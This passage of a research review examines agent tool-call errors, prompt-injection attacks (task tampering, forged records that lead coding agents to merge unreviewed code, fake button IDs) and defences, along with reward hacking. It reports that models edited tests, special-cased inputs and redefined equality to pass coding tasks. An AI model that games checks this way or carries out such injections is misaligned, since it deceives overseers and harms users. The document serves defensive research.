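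| Bandi and colleagues, 20 models, about 6,900 failures | 9.0% wrong tool, 10.5% no tool, 18.7% stopped early | 6.9% |
| Fang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, single-tool tasks | 71% wrong tool | 10–20% |
| Fang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, hardest tasks | 95% wrong tool | 4.9% |

The benchmarks have real differences in how hard it is to find the right tool. The shop in τ-bench has 15 tools with distinct purposes, and GPT-4o usually picked a suitable one. A collection of 47,000 tools contains many near-duplicates. The benchmarks also differ in how hard it is to supply the right argument values. In τ-bench the agent must find one lamp in a large inventory, and in PTBench it must supply details that the user never mentioned.

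The ToolMATH experiments show the effect of tool choice more directly, because Choi and colleagues changed which tools were available instead of labelling failures afterwards. GPT-4o-mini solved 57.9% of the problems when it had only the needed tools and 55.3% when five irrelevant tools were added. Irrelevant tools therefore can't explain most of its failures, since it failed 42.1% of the problems without them. Llama3-8B's accuracy on problems where it used a tool fell further, from 23.7% to 15.8%, but it failed most of these problems even when it had only the needed tools.

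The studies also define a wrong argument differently. Yao and colleagues include any value that leads to the wrong outcome. Fang and colleagues count an argument as wrong only when the call fails, for example because a required field is missing or the tool returns an error. A body-mass calculator given a height of 107 centimetres instead of 170 would still return a number, so Fang and colleagues would not count an error.

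### How wrong tools hide wrong arguments

The low figure in the last row of the table has another cause. Fang and colleagues label only the first error in each failed run, and they look for errors in a fixed order. They check whether the run has too many or too few steps, then whether the tool matches the reference, and finally whether the parameters caused the call to fail. Once they find a wrong tool, they don't examine the arguments of that call or any later one. They therefore call the drop in parameter errors on the hardest tasks artificial.

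In this invented example, an agent gets the arguments wrong in 20% of the calls for which it has chosen the right tool. The table shows how strong the effect can be over 100 one-call tasks as the agent chooses the wrong tool more often.

| Wrong tool | Right tool | Wrong arguments | Share of failures due to arguments | Wrong arguments given the right tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 18 | 64% | 20% |
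| 50 | 50 | 10 | 17% | 20% |
| 80 | 20 | 4 | 5% | 20% |

The agent fills in arguments equally badly in every row, but the share of failures due to arguments falls from 64% to 5%. Someone who saw only that share might conclude that the agent rarely gets arguments wrong anymore.

More generally, let `p` be the probability of a wrong tool and `q` the probability of wrong arguments given the right tool. Among first errors of these two kinds, the share due to arguments is

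`(1 − p)q / (p + (1 − p)q)`

If `p` and `q` stay the same at every step, this formula holds for runs of any length, because the relative odds of the two errors are the same at each step until one occurs. Longer tasks alone therefore wouldn't raise the share of wrong tools from 71% to 95%. On the hardest tasks, the right tool must also have been harder to find at each step, or the other errors must have been rarer.

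We can also use the formula to work backwards. On the hardest tasks, wrong arguments were about 0.052 times as common as wrong tools, so `q` is about `0.052 × p / (1 − p)`. If the agent picks the wrong tool 10% of the time, `q` is 0.6%. If it picks the wrong tool 90% of the time, `q` is 46%. The published shares therefore fit both an agent that almost never gets an argument wrong and one that does so nearly half the time. The shares alone can't establish whether the model handles arguments fairly well once it has found the right tool, as Fang and colleagues suggest from the 10–20% on simpler tasks.

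A benchmark should therefore report argument accuracy only over calls that used the right tool, and give the number of such calls. That accuracy is the second factor in the failure-rate formula. PTBench doesn't report it, but it can be estimated from the accuracies PTBench publishes for tool names and argument values over all queries. If every query with correct values also had the correct tool name, GPT-4-turbo got the values right in about 38% of the cases where it chose the right tool.

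Conditional figures can mislead because each agent's behavior determines which cases it is judged on. When given only the needed tools in ToolMATH, GPT-5 used a tool on 3.9% of the problems and answered all of those correctly, while Claude-4.6 used tools on 65.6% and answered 97.9% of those correctly. We can't conclude that GPT-5 is better with tools, because it may have used them only on problems it was very likely to get right. Similarly, an agent that finds the right tool only for easy requests will seem good at supplying arguments. An evaluator can avoid this by giving every agent the correct history and tool at each step and scoring the arguments it supplies.

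The 95% may also be too high. Fang and colleagues count a tool as wrong whenever it differs from the reference, but their collection includes several body mass index calculators that do nearly the same job. Kamiński and colleagues found that interchangeable tools are common on live servers. In a separate test, the ToolWeaver model ranked a relevant tool first for 88% of the hardest queries. That test measured only the model's first choice for a whole request, so it doesn't contradict the 95%, but it suggests the model is better at finding suitable tools than the failure labels imply.

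### Recent models

In May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest score on MCP-Atlas, passing 82.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.2%. Bandi and colleagues also report the share of each model's failures that fell into each type. Multiplying these shares by the number of failed tasks gives a rough count for each type, which we can compare between an older and a newer model from the same developer.

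| Model | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Wrong tool | Wrong parameters | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 232 | 27 | 21 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 209 | 4 | 25 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 294 | 29 | 18 | 122 |
| GPT-5.5 | 247 | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 419 | 47 | 34 | 59 |
| GLM-5.1 | 244 | 8 | 34 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 297 | 25 | 12 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 218 | 24 | 21 | 93 |

In the first three pairs, the newer model chose the wrong tool much less often but used wrong parameters as often or more often. For Claude Opus 4.7, wrong parameters caused about seven times as many failures as wrong tools. We would expect this if reducing one kind of error exposed another. Between the two Claude models, failures from wrong tools and early stopping together fell by about 100 per 1,000 tasks, but total failures fell by only 23. Many runs that would have stopped early with the older model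 may now continue until they fail in another way.

The labelling could also explain part of the pattern. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 come from three different developers, but stopping early accounts for almost the same share of their failures, between 3.6% and 3.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped early in 42.8% of its failures, and Muse Spark in 11.4%. The close match among the first three might be a coincidence, or the judge might have treated one batch of runs differently from the rest. A second judge would have to label the same failures before we could conclude that newer agents mainly get arguments wrong. Muse Spark was the most successful of the 20, yet more of its failures came from wrong tools (8.9%) than from wrong parameters (5.2%).

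On τ-Emotion-Bench, published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 had the highest average score with the easier of the two simulated customers, 78.6%, but it completed only 66.5% of the tasks in all three attempts. With the harder customer, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best, averaging 55.9% and completing 32.2% of the tasks in all three attempts. Because agents often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another, an error label from a single run is weak evidence of how the agent generally behaves. The 2024 breakdown for GPT-4o has the same limitation because it used one run per task.

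### Harm and scoring faults behind a pass rate

A pass rate gives every failure the same weight, whether the agent gives up on a booking or buys the wrong ticket. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents on several benchmarks and inspects their logs, includes cases in which an agent used the wrong payment method, booked a flight from the wrong origin or chose the wrong cabin class. Each agent took the kind of step the customer wanted, so checking only the tool's name would miss the error. A customer whose agent gives up can try again, but these customers have a charge or a ticket to undo. A benchmark that compares databases could easily report this difference by separating runs that changed nothing from runs that made a wrong change.

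Passing runs can also contain errors. In MCP-Atlas, an answer passes if it covers at least 75% of the expected facts, so it can get one of five completely wrong and still pass. When Bandi and colleagues raised the threshold to 90%, Muse Spark's pass rate fell from 82.2% to 71.2%. Their scoring instructions also generally count a number as correct if it is within 5% of the expected one. An answer of $125 would therefore match an invoice for $120, which might be close enough in a research summary but not in a payment.

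An agent can also take unauthorized steps that the final state doesn't reveal. Singh and colleagues looked for violations of the written policy, such as acting without the customer's confirmation. In the telecom domain, the violation rate reached about 91% for some customer emotions, even among the stronger models.

Finally, the scorer may be wrong. In the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, experts disagreed with about 19% of the benchmark verdicts they reviewed. Such faults can distort the split between wrong arguments and wrong actions in either direction. A scorer that doesn't accept an interchangeable tool records a false wrong-action error, and one that doesn't accept an equivalent spelling of a name records a false wrong-argument error. If a run passes because the agent wrongly did nothing, the error isn't counted.

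Task writers make mistakes too. Singh and colleagues reviewed all 580 of their tasks by hand before release and corrected 101. Yao and colleagues examined failed runs from τ-bench and found that four of them, a tenth of the total, were caused by faulty customer instructions. They found these errors only by reading the runs, because the automatic score had counted all four against the agent.

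## Prompt injection that replaces the task or changes a value in it

Ordinary benchmarks count accidental errors, but an attacker who uses prompt injection can choose which error to aim for. Suppose a stranger emails the user who wants the plumber paid. The email might lead the agent to forward the user's contacts. This is task redirection, in which the agent pursues the attacker's task. Or the email might lead the agent to pay the right invoice but the wrong amount, $1,200. This is task tampering, in which the agent continues the user's task but the attacker corrupts one decision within it.

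Most tests of prompt injection have used redirection, which replaces the agent's task. Recent experiments show that agents and defences that stop almost all of those attacks can still let through tampering, which changes a value in the task. Most of these experiments do not compare how hard wrong arguments and wrong actions are to detect, so they do not show that wrong arguments are harder.

### Planted text read as an instruction or as trusted data

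In their work on agent data injection, Choi and colleagues divide what the model receives into three parts. `I` is the instructions from the developer and the user. `T` is trusted data, which the tools or the agent's software generate, such as an email's sender address or the record of earlier tool calls. `U` is untrusted data, which outsiders can write, such as the email's body. The attacker can add text `A` only to `U`.

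When an instruction injection works, the model responds almost as if `A` were one of its instructions:

`model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)`

When an agent data injection works, the model responds almost as if a tool had supplied `A` as trusted data:

`model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)`

The left-hand sides are identical because the attacker does the same thing in both cases. The only difference is how the model interprets the planted text. In a data injection, the instructions don't change, so the agent continues the user's task with false data.

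For example, the stranger could send an email whose body contains text laid out like a second email from Reed Plumbing, giving a total of $1,200. The mail program stores this as one email from the stranger, but the model may read it as two and treat the plumber's name on the second as verified by the mail service. The agent then does the task the user asked for but pays the wrong amount.

Attacks on databases have long used misplaced punctuation to pass off data as something else, but they work only if the punctuation is exact. A language model infers structure from context, so an approximate imitation can be enough. Choi and colleagues tested six models on structured records such as emails, calendar entries and web pages. The attacks succeeded 31% to 43% of the time with records in JSON, a common format for tool results, and 33% to 100% of the time with summaries of web pages. In the JSON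 tests, a complete fake record worked much better than a few loose fake fields, which succeeded 12% to 20% of the time.

### The test on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. An agent works on ordinary tasks in these settings, and some of the material it reads contains planted text. Choi and colleagues used 96 of the tasks and 935 existing instruction attacks, and wrote 108 data attacks. Their agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

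Without added defences, the instruction attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time (about 2 of 935) and the data attacks 49.1% of the time (about 53 of 108). The success rate of instruction attacks stayed below 1% under every defence. The table shows the results for the data attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Screens incoming text for injections | 50.0% |
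| AlignmentCheck | Asks a model whether each action fits the request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan, then has separate agents carry it out | 40.7% |
| Randomization | Adds unpredictable codes to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Adds information-flow control | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tools and some argument values | 22.2% |
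| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence between values | 0% |

Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the instruction attacks and none of the data attacks, which contain no instructions. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. It referred the other 14 to a human, but identified the planted data as the problem in only one.

Progent stopped attacks when its rules happened to restrict the corrupted argument. Randomization worked when the attacker had to forge a particular field, but an extra item in a list, such as a fake transaction included in a total, could still fool the agent. CaMeL's normal setting had a bug that dropped the labels on some untrusted data. In its strict setting, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent and 81.4% for Progent.

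The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% does not compare wrong actions with wrong arguments. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) classified AgentDojo's attacks in *The Devil is in the Context* and found that some aim to change which tools the agent uses and others only the content it produces. The 935 instruction attacks therefore include some that target an argument or an answer. Some of the data attacks succeed by making the agent's final answer false, without any faulty tool call.

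The two sets of attacks differ in other ways too. AgentDojo's attacks had been public for more than a year when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, while the data attacks were new. Developers also now train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text. The result is good evidence that this training gives little protection against forged records, but it can't show which part of a tool call is easier to corrupt.

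### A benchmark of tampered tasks

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of attacks that all tamper with the user's task. They count planted text as an injection, whatever its wording, if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. If the source does have that authority, a false statement is misinformation. For example, a plumber who lies about the price of a repair is misinforming the agent, while a stranger who tries to set that price is attempting an injection.

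In one case, a user asks the agent to resolve a dispute about a damaged item and says the platform's order record determines the refund. The record authorizes $899.99. The buyer's evidence, which the agent also has to read, contains false text designed to raise the refund to $1,074.99. The agent should issue a refund either way, so the attack needs to change only the amount.

The false text can support the larger amount in several ways. Zhang and colleagues distinguish six beliefs it can target, based on the standard parts of a decision problem: what the agent wants, how it chooses, what its actions will do, which actions are possible, what its observations mean and what is currently true. Within each case, they varied only the targeted belief and kept the task, the attacker and the harmful outcome the same. The table shows the average success rate of each kind of attack across five models,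 with no defence and with a filter that removes suspicious text before the agent reads it.

| Belief targeted | False content in the refund case | No defence | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A demand for the larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Rule for choosing | An invented policy that adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Consequences | A warning that a smaller refund will backfire | 13.7% | 2.7% |
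| Available options | A claim that the system can't process less | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| Meaning of an observation | A claim that $899.99 leaves out repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Current state | A claim that $1,074.99 is the authorized total | 18.6% | 12.1% |
| Several at once | A combination of such reasons | 21.8% | 14.0% |

Without a defence, attack success differed only modestly depending on which belief was attacked. After Zhang and colleagues allowed for chance differences between cases, only attacks on the rule for choosing clearly succeeded more often than attacks on the goal. The gap is much clearer with the filter, where attacks on the current state succeeded 9.7 percentage points more often than attacks on the goal (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 14.0 points).

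The benchmark has 90 cases, set in a company's office software, an open-source code repository and an online marketplace. Zhang and colleagues designed 111 cases with the help of a language model, had two people check each one independently, and discarded those they couldn't repair. They wrote up to three versions of each attack, which gave 1,343 attacks on single beliefs and 90 combined ones. They note that AgentDojo instead combines 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals to get 629 test cases, so most of its attacks were not written for the task they appear in.

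Each model attempted every task once without an attack and once with each attack.

| Model, no defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 23.2% | 94.4% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6% | 97.8% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.4% | 87.8% | 81.6% |
| GLM-5 | 12.9% | 97.8% | 86.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.1% | 98.9% | 89.6% |

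They then repeated all the runs with seven defences. They tested the filter from the earlier table both alone and with the other checks in DRIFT, the system it belongs to. The next table gives the average result across the five models, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
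| None | | 17.0% (11.1–23.2) | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks where tool results begin and end | 15.6% (8.1–22.1) | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Progent | Checks calls against rules for tools and arguments | 15.4% (9.8–24.8) | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each result | 10.4% (4.7–16.6) | 98.5% | 89.4% |
| ARGUS | Requires evidence for calls that change something | 9.8% (5.7–14.5) | 78.9% | 69.8% |
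| DRIFT, all parts | Filters text, then checks calls against a plan | 7.0% (6.0–9.0) | 88.9% | 83.4% |
| DRIFT, filter only | Removes suspicious text | 6.6% (5.0–7.8) | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| CaMeL | Accepts important values only from trusted fields | 1.3% (1.0–1.7) | 13.3% | 13.9% |

DRIFT's filter is the best compromise here, because it stops more than half of the attacks without reducing the number of tasks the agent completes. CaMeL stops nearly all of the attacks, but with it the agent completes only 13% of its ordinary tasks and also makes few calls that an attacker could corrupt. These are adaptations of the published systems to one agent, so the originals might do better or worse.

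The average success rate understates what a persistent attacker could do by planting several different claims, because the attacker can succeed even if most of them fail. With DRIFT's filter, only 6.6% of attacks worked, but an average model fell for at least one of the single-belief attacks in about 32 of the 90 cases, compared with about 51 without a defence.

Average attack success also fell, from 17.0% to 8.9%, when the system prompt briefly explained which sources outranked others in that business. The models still completed 99.3% of tasks when there was no attack. Zhang and colleagues warn that these results may overstate the benefit, because the prompt spells out the same principles they used to build the cases.

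### Why checks on tool names blocked nothing

Zhang and colleagues recorded what happened each time an agent running GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted a corrupted call under Progent or the full version of DRIFT.

| Defence and model | Corrupted calls attempted | Blocked | Attack took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT, GLM-5 | 26 | 0 | 24 |
| DRIFT, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31 | 3 | 27 |
| Progent, GLM-5 | 64 | 5 | 52 |
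| Progent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 | 3 | 41 |

Progent and DRIFT blocked 11 of 173 corrupted calls, all through checks on arguments. None of the blocks came from their checks on tools, which were Progent's list of permitted tools, DRIFT's comparison of each call with its planned sequence, and a model that DRIFT uses to review calls outside the plan.

As with the $1,200 payment to the plumber, the corrupted call uses the expected tool at the expected point. Any rule that rejected the inflated refund based only on which tool was called would also reject the correct refund.

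The zero is partly due to the benchmark's design. Zhang and colleagues chose attacks that use tools the task already needs, so it doesn't measure how often attackers in general leave the agent's choice of tool unchanged. The weakness of the argument checks is more informative, because those checks could in principle have caught the attacks.

They mostly failed because the user's request doesn't include the right amount, only where to find it. A defence that writes its rules from the request alone has no figure to compare with $1,074.99. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *METAPI*, traced this problem in their version of DRIFT, which lists the expected arguments before the agent starts. If an argument's value isn't known at that point, the later check skips it. The list can record that a recipient should come from a certain file, but nothing verifies that it did.

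Extra checks can also interfere with legitimate work. Adding DRIFT's plan and argument checks to its filter didn't reduce attack success, but it lowered task completion without an attack from 98.0% to 88.9%. Progent's small improvement over no defence could be due to chance, and it lowered task completion by about 20 points. On AgentDojo, though, Progent cut the success rate of data attacks by more than half, probably because a rule could specify the values of more of the corrupted arguments there.

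### What the model misreads, what it believes and what it gets wrong

These experiments vary three things that are easy to confuse, and knowing one doesn't tell us the other two. Choi and colleagues study what the model takes the planted text to be. Zhang and colleagues study which of the agent's beliefs the text changes. The distinction between wrong actions and wrong arguments concerns the resulting call.

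| Planted text | What the model takes it for | Belief that changes | What comes out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for a larger refund | An instruction | The goal | The amount (argument) |
| Claim that a larger refund is authorized | The buyer's statement, or an official record | The current state | The amount (argument) |
| Fake button in a product review | Part of the web page | What a button does | The button clicked (argument) |
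| Fake record of a code review | The agent's own earlier work | What the agent has already done | Merging without review (action) |
| Demand to pay an invoice the user wanted summarized | An instruction | The goal | An unrequested payment (action) |

The product review comes from an attack that Choi and colleagues demonstrated on three web-browsing agents, including Claude in Chrome. The user asks for a summary of a product's reviews. One review contains text that looks like an entry for a button that shows more reviews, but it has the ID number of the button that buys the product. The agent clicks it to continue reading. The agent chose the right tool, clicking, but gave it the wrong button number. A scorer who classifies errors by effect would still call the purchase a wrong action. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives buttons random IDs that an attacker can't predict.

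In the code-review case, false data leads to a wrong action. A user asks a coding agent to review a proposed change and merge it if it looks good. The attacker writes the change's description to look like a record of the agent having already read the code and found it harmless. The agent then skips the review and merges the malicious code. Every argument in the merge call is correct, because it names the change the user asked about, but the agent should have reviewed the code instead of merging it at that point. Choi and colleagues succeeded with this attack against Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, even though all three asked the user to approve the merge.

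An injected instruction can also change a value without changing the action. Choi and colleagues describe instruction injection as making the agent abandon the user's task, but their equation doesn't require that. A model that treats a demand for a larger refund as an instruction will still resolve the dispute. Chang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks for a summary of an invoice and a planted instruction tells the agent to report the total as $50 instead of $500. They list the effect on the agent's tools as one of nine separate dimensions, along with others such as whether the attack is related to the user's topic and whether it waits for a condition.

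The agent can fail even if the model misreads nothing. In the refund case, the model may correctly identify the text as the buyer's and still believe it. Preventing the model from confusing the buyer's evidence with the order record would stop agent data injection, but the agent could still trust the wrong party.

Another marketplace case shows that an attack's success can depend on what it leads the agent to believe. A buyer says a used camera shoots 8 frames per second instead of the advertised 20, and the platform's policy treats such measurements as objective evidence. The seller wants the agent to deny the refund. In one set of examples, a direct order to deny it fooled none of the five models, while a false report of a test at a repair centre fooled three. In the log, the error is a single argument, `deny_refund` instead of `approve_refund`, but denying a refund is a different action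 from approving one. Whether the error counts as a wrong argument or a wrong action therefore depends again on the tool's design.

Zhang and colleagues group cases by whether the harm appears in a structured part of the call or in text that the agent writes, so their results don't separate wrong actions from wrong arguments. The structured group includes calls to a different tool as well as altered amounts and recipients. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 15.5% of the time in the structured group and 19.2% in the free-text group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger for attacks on the goal, which succeeded 22.9% of the time when the harm appeared in free text but only 9.4% when it appeared in a structured value. Attacks on the current state showed the opposite pattern, with success rates of 12.7% for free text and 23.3% for structured values, although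 that difference is less certain.

### Whether corrupted arguments are harder to detect

Wang and colleagues' METAPI toolkit turns ordinary agent benchmarks into tests of prompt injection. It searches a successful run for text that an outsider could have written, proposes a harmful goal, and rewrites the planted text up to 12 times based on how the agent responds. It produced 104 "action-deflection" attacks, which alter a step the task needs, and 79 "action-injection" attacks, which add a step.

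The toolkit also checks who owns the text. A business may change the amount on its own bill, so this doesn't count as an attack, but changing the amount through an unrelated email does. In one attack, a restaurant's product listing falsely stated that the customer's workplace had moved. The restaurant can describe its food but can't decide where the customer wants it delivered. The agent sent the order to the attacker's address even after the simulated customer questioned it.

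Without a defence, attacks on DeepSeek's V4 Flash model succeeded 50.0% of the time on AppWorld (tasks in everyday apps), 45.9% on VitaBench (customer service) and 44.4% on Terminal-Bench (tasks where the agent's only tool is a shell). More than 20% of the attacks on AppWorld still succeeded against more robust models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. No defence combined high task completion with strong protection on all three benchmarks. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but on AppWorld the agent completed only 33.7% of the work, and in many runs it never reached the planted text.

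On AppWorld, attacks that altered a needed step succeeded more often than attacks that added a new one. This fits the claim, but the comparison is small, with 36 attacks of the first type and 15 of the second. The scoring also differed, since a program judged every altered step, while a language model told to be strict judged 9 of the 15 added ones. The two types don't correspond exactly to wrong arguments and wrong actions either. In one case, the agent deleted emails the user had asked it to keep, along with the ones it was supposed to delete. Wang and colleagues count this as altering a needed step, although the agent made extra calls.

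Chang and colleagues tested a similar idea on 40 attacks from AgentDojo's office tasks, all of which had failed against GPT-5.6-Luna. They had a language model rewrite each attack so that it changed only content, stayed on the user's topic and took effect only under a stated condition. Seven of the rewritten attacks succeeded when no defence was added.

| Defence | Original attacks that succeeded | Rewritten attacks that succeeded |
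|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 17.5% |
| MELON | 0% | 20.0% |
| DeBERTa text classifier | 0% | 7.5% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 7.5% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 2.5% |

The rewriting changed three properties at once, so we can't attribute the increase to any one of them. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time without the user's task and raises an alarm if both runs produce a similar call, since such a call must come from the planted text. It can miss a conditional attack because the condition isn't met in the second run. It can also miss an attack on an argument because the agent has no reason to make the altered call without the user's task. Either would explain MELON's poor result. Chang and colleagues say that their categories don't rank attacks by how hard they are to detect, because this depends on what a defence can observe and what it checks.

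The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues is a better test of defences that inspect incoming text, because it varies the planted text while keeping the harmful outcome the same. DRIFT's filter completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks on the goal, but only 26% to 34% of those on the current state or the meaning of an observation. In the refund case, all of these attacks lead to the same wrong amount in the same call, so the corrupted argument can't be why the filter found some of them more easily. The filter probably found demands more easily because they look like injections, whereas false statements of fact resemble the rest of the evidence.

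Rewording the attacks made them harder to detect, whichever belief they targeted. Zhang and colleagues had each attack rewritten up to three times to evade a separate detector that saw only the message containing the attack. The detector's success rate fell from 99% to 74% for attacks on the goal, and from 66% to 32% for attacks on the current state.

The agents showed the same bias when they noticed planted text themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly rejected it in 44% of the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, and GLM-5 in 25%. When they rejected a demand aimed at the goal, Claude called it manipulation 69% of the time and GLM-5 38%. Both models did so least often for false claims about the current state or the meaning of an observation. In another 43% of Claude's runs and 62% of GLM-5's, the agent avoided the error without mentioning the planted text, which kept the user safe but left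 the attack unreported.

Which part of the call is wrong does matter for defences that inspect the call, as the failure of the tool checks shows. Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it. In the refund case, this check would reject $1,074.99 whichever belief the attacker targeted, because the amount in the order record is $899.99. It would not stop the agent from merging unreviewed code, since the only argument in that call came from the user.

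## Reward hacking through the choice of action or its contents

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker when the score used in its training or testing favours something other than the task. A reward function is the formula that turns an agent's behaviour into a score during training. It is misspecified if behaviour the designer doesn't want can score higher than behaviour the designer does want. The agent can then raise its score with a wrong action, such as editing the ledger to show invoices as paid, or with a wrong argument, such as paying one cent on each invoice.

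Reward hacking has occurred through both the contents of an action and the choice of action. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which an algorithm had to land a simulated aircraft. It got a perfect score by creating a force so large that the simulator's number overflowed to zero. The task called for a force, but not one of that absurd size. The paper also cites a test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which some models tricked the scorer by replacing a program's time function, an action that was not part of the task.

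### Coding tasks that only a cheat can pass

Programmers check code with tests, which run it on fixed inputs and compare the results with expected values. An agent that can't pass the tests honestly could edit them, or it could edit the solution as asked but tailor it to the tested inputs. A normal benchmark records a pass in either case.

To detect passes gained by cheating, Zhong and colleagues changed the tests so that no correct solution could pass. They made two kinds of altered task. "One-off" versions change one expected value. In one of these, the agent had to count certain integers between 10 and 20, and the test expected 3 instead of the right answer, 2. "Conflicting" versions require two different results for the same input. The instructions told agents to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed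 had cheated.

The tasks were 103 short problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench, both coding benchmarks. Eight models attempted them. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI's o3 on 49%.

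Zhong and colleagues found four strategies in the logs.

| Strategy | Example | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the tests | Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed "is not" to "is" in a test | Wrong action |
| Special-case the test | GPT-4.1 checked for a name that only the test used | Wrong argument |
| Keep a hidden record | Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted calls and changed its answer on the second | Wrong argument |
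| Redefine equality | GPT-5 returned an object that counts as equal to any text | Wrong argument |

The last column classifies errors by plan because the tool's name can't distinguish wrong actions from wrong arguments. An agent can use the same text editor on the test file and the solution file, so classifying by tool name would treat an edited test as just a wrong file path.

Claude Opus 4 sorted the successful cheats into the four strategies. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four strategies in more than 14% of theirs. On the one-off tasks, the OpenAI models mostly special-cased the test. Models with similar cheating rates can therefore use very different strategies.

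This difference determines which protections work. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, agents could no longer cheat by editing them. That helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still special-case the tests or redefine equality. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

In the basic setup of the LiveCodeBench experiments, the model had no tools and could only submit a solution, so it could cheat through the contents of its solution but not by editing the tests. With a loose prompt that still said not to modify the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting tasks. That ban did almost nothing because all the cheating was in the contents of a permitted action. A stricter prompt, which told the model to stop at a flawed test and not to shape its code to pass, reduced GPT-5's cheating to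 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt also asked the model to "pass all tests", so some of that cheating reflects conflicting instructions.

Some of the cheating also depended on which actions the agent could take. In the main experiments, an agent whose submission failed had to keep trying. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

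### Partial credit for a useless tool call

Developers also train models to use tools with rewards that score the parts of a call separately. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, compare each call with a reference call. The agent gets up to one point for the tool name, up to one for the set of parameter names, and one for each value that matches exactly. If `S` is the number of points earned and `S_max` the number available, the correctness reward is

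`R = 6 × S / S_max − 3`

which runs from −3 to 3. A further point for correct formatting doesn't affect the comparison below.

The payment to the plumber has three parameters, so `S_max` is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5.

| Call | Name | Parameter names | Values | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_money("Reed Plumbing", 120, "Invoice 118")` | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| `send_money("Reed Plumbing", 1200, "Invoice 118")` | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
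| `send_money("Reed Plumbing", 120, "118")` | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| `send_money("", 0, "")` | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| `check_balance()` | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.0 |

The agent loses no more points for paying ten times too much than for shortening the memo. The reward also penalizes a wrong argument less than a wrong action. The agent loses 1.2 points for one wrong value here, and would lose only 0.6 with an eight-parameter tool, but it loses all six points for choosing the wrong tool.

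Training can still reinforce the fourth call, even though it sends no money to anyone. Qian and colleagues use a method that samples four responses to each request and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the agent checks the balance three times and makes the empty payment once. The average reward is −2.4, so the empty payment scores 1.8 above average and each balance check 0.6 below. Training then makes the empty payment more likely, although checking the balance first might be prudent. With an all-or-nothing reward, all four responses would score the same and the agent would learn nothing from them.

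The correct call still has the highest reward, so the empty payment raises the agent's reward only while it can't find the right values. Qian and colleagues' experiments also suggest that partial credit does more good than harm. They trained three small models with each reward and tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which includes requests that none of the offered tools can serve. A model should decline to call a tool for those.

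| Model | Overall accuracy, partial credit | Overall accuracy, all-or-nothing | Rightly declined, untrained | Rightly declined, partial credit | Rightly declined, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.2% | 36.7% | 82.5% | 56.4% | 12.2% |
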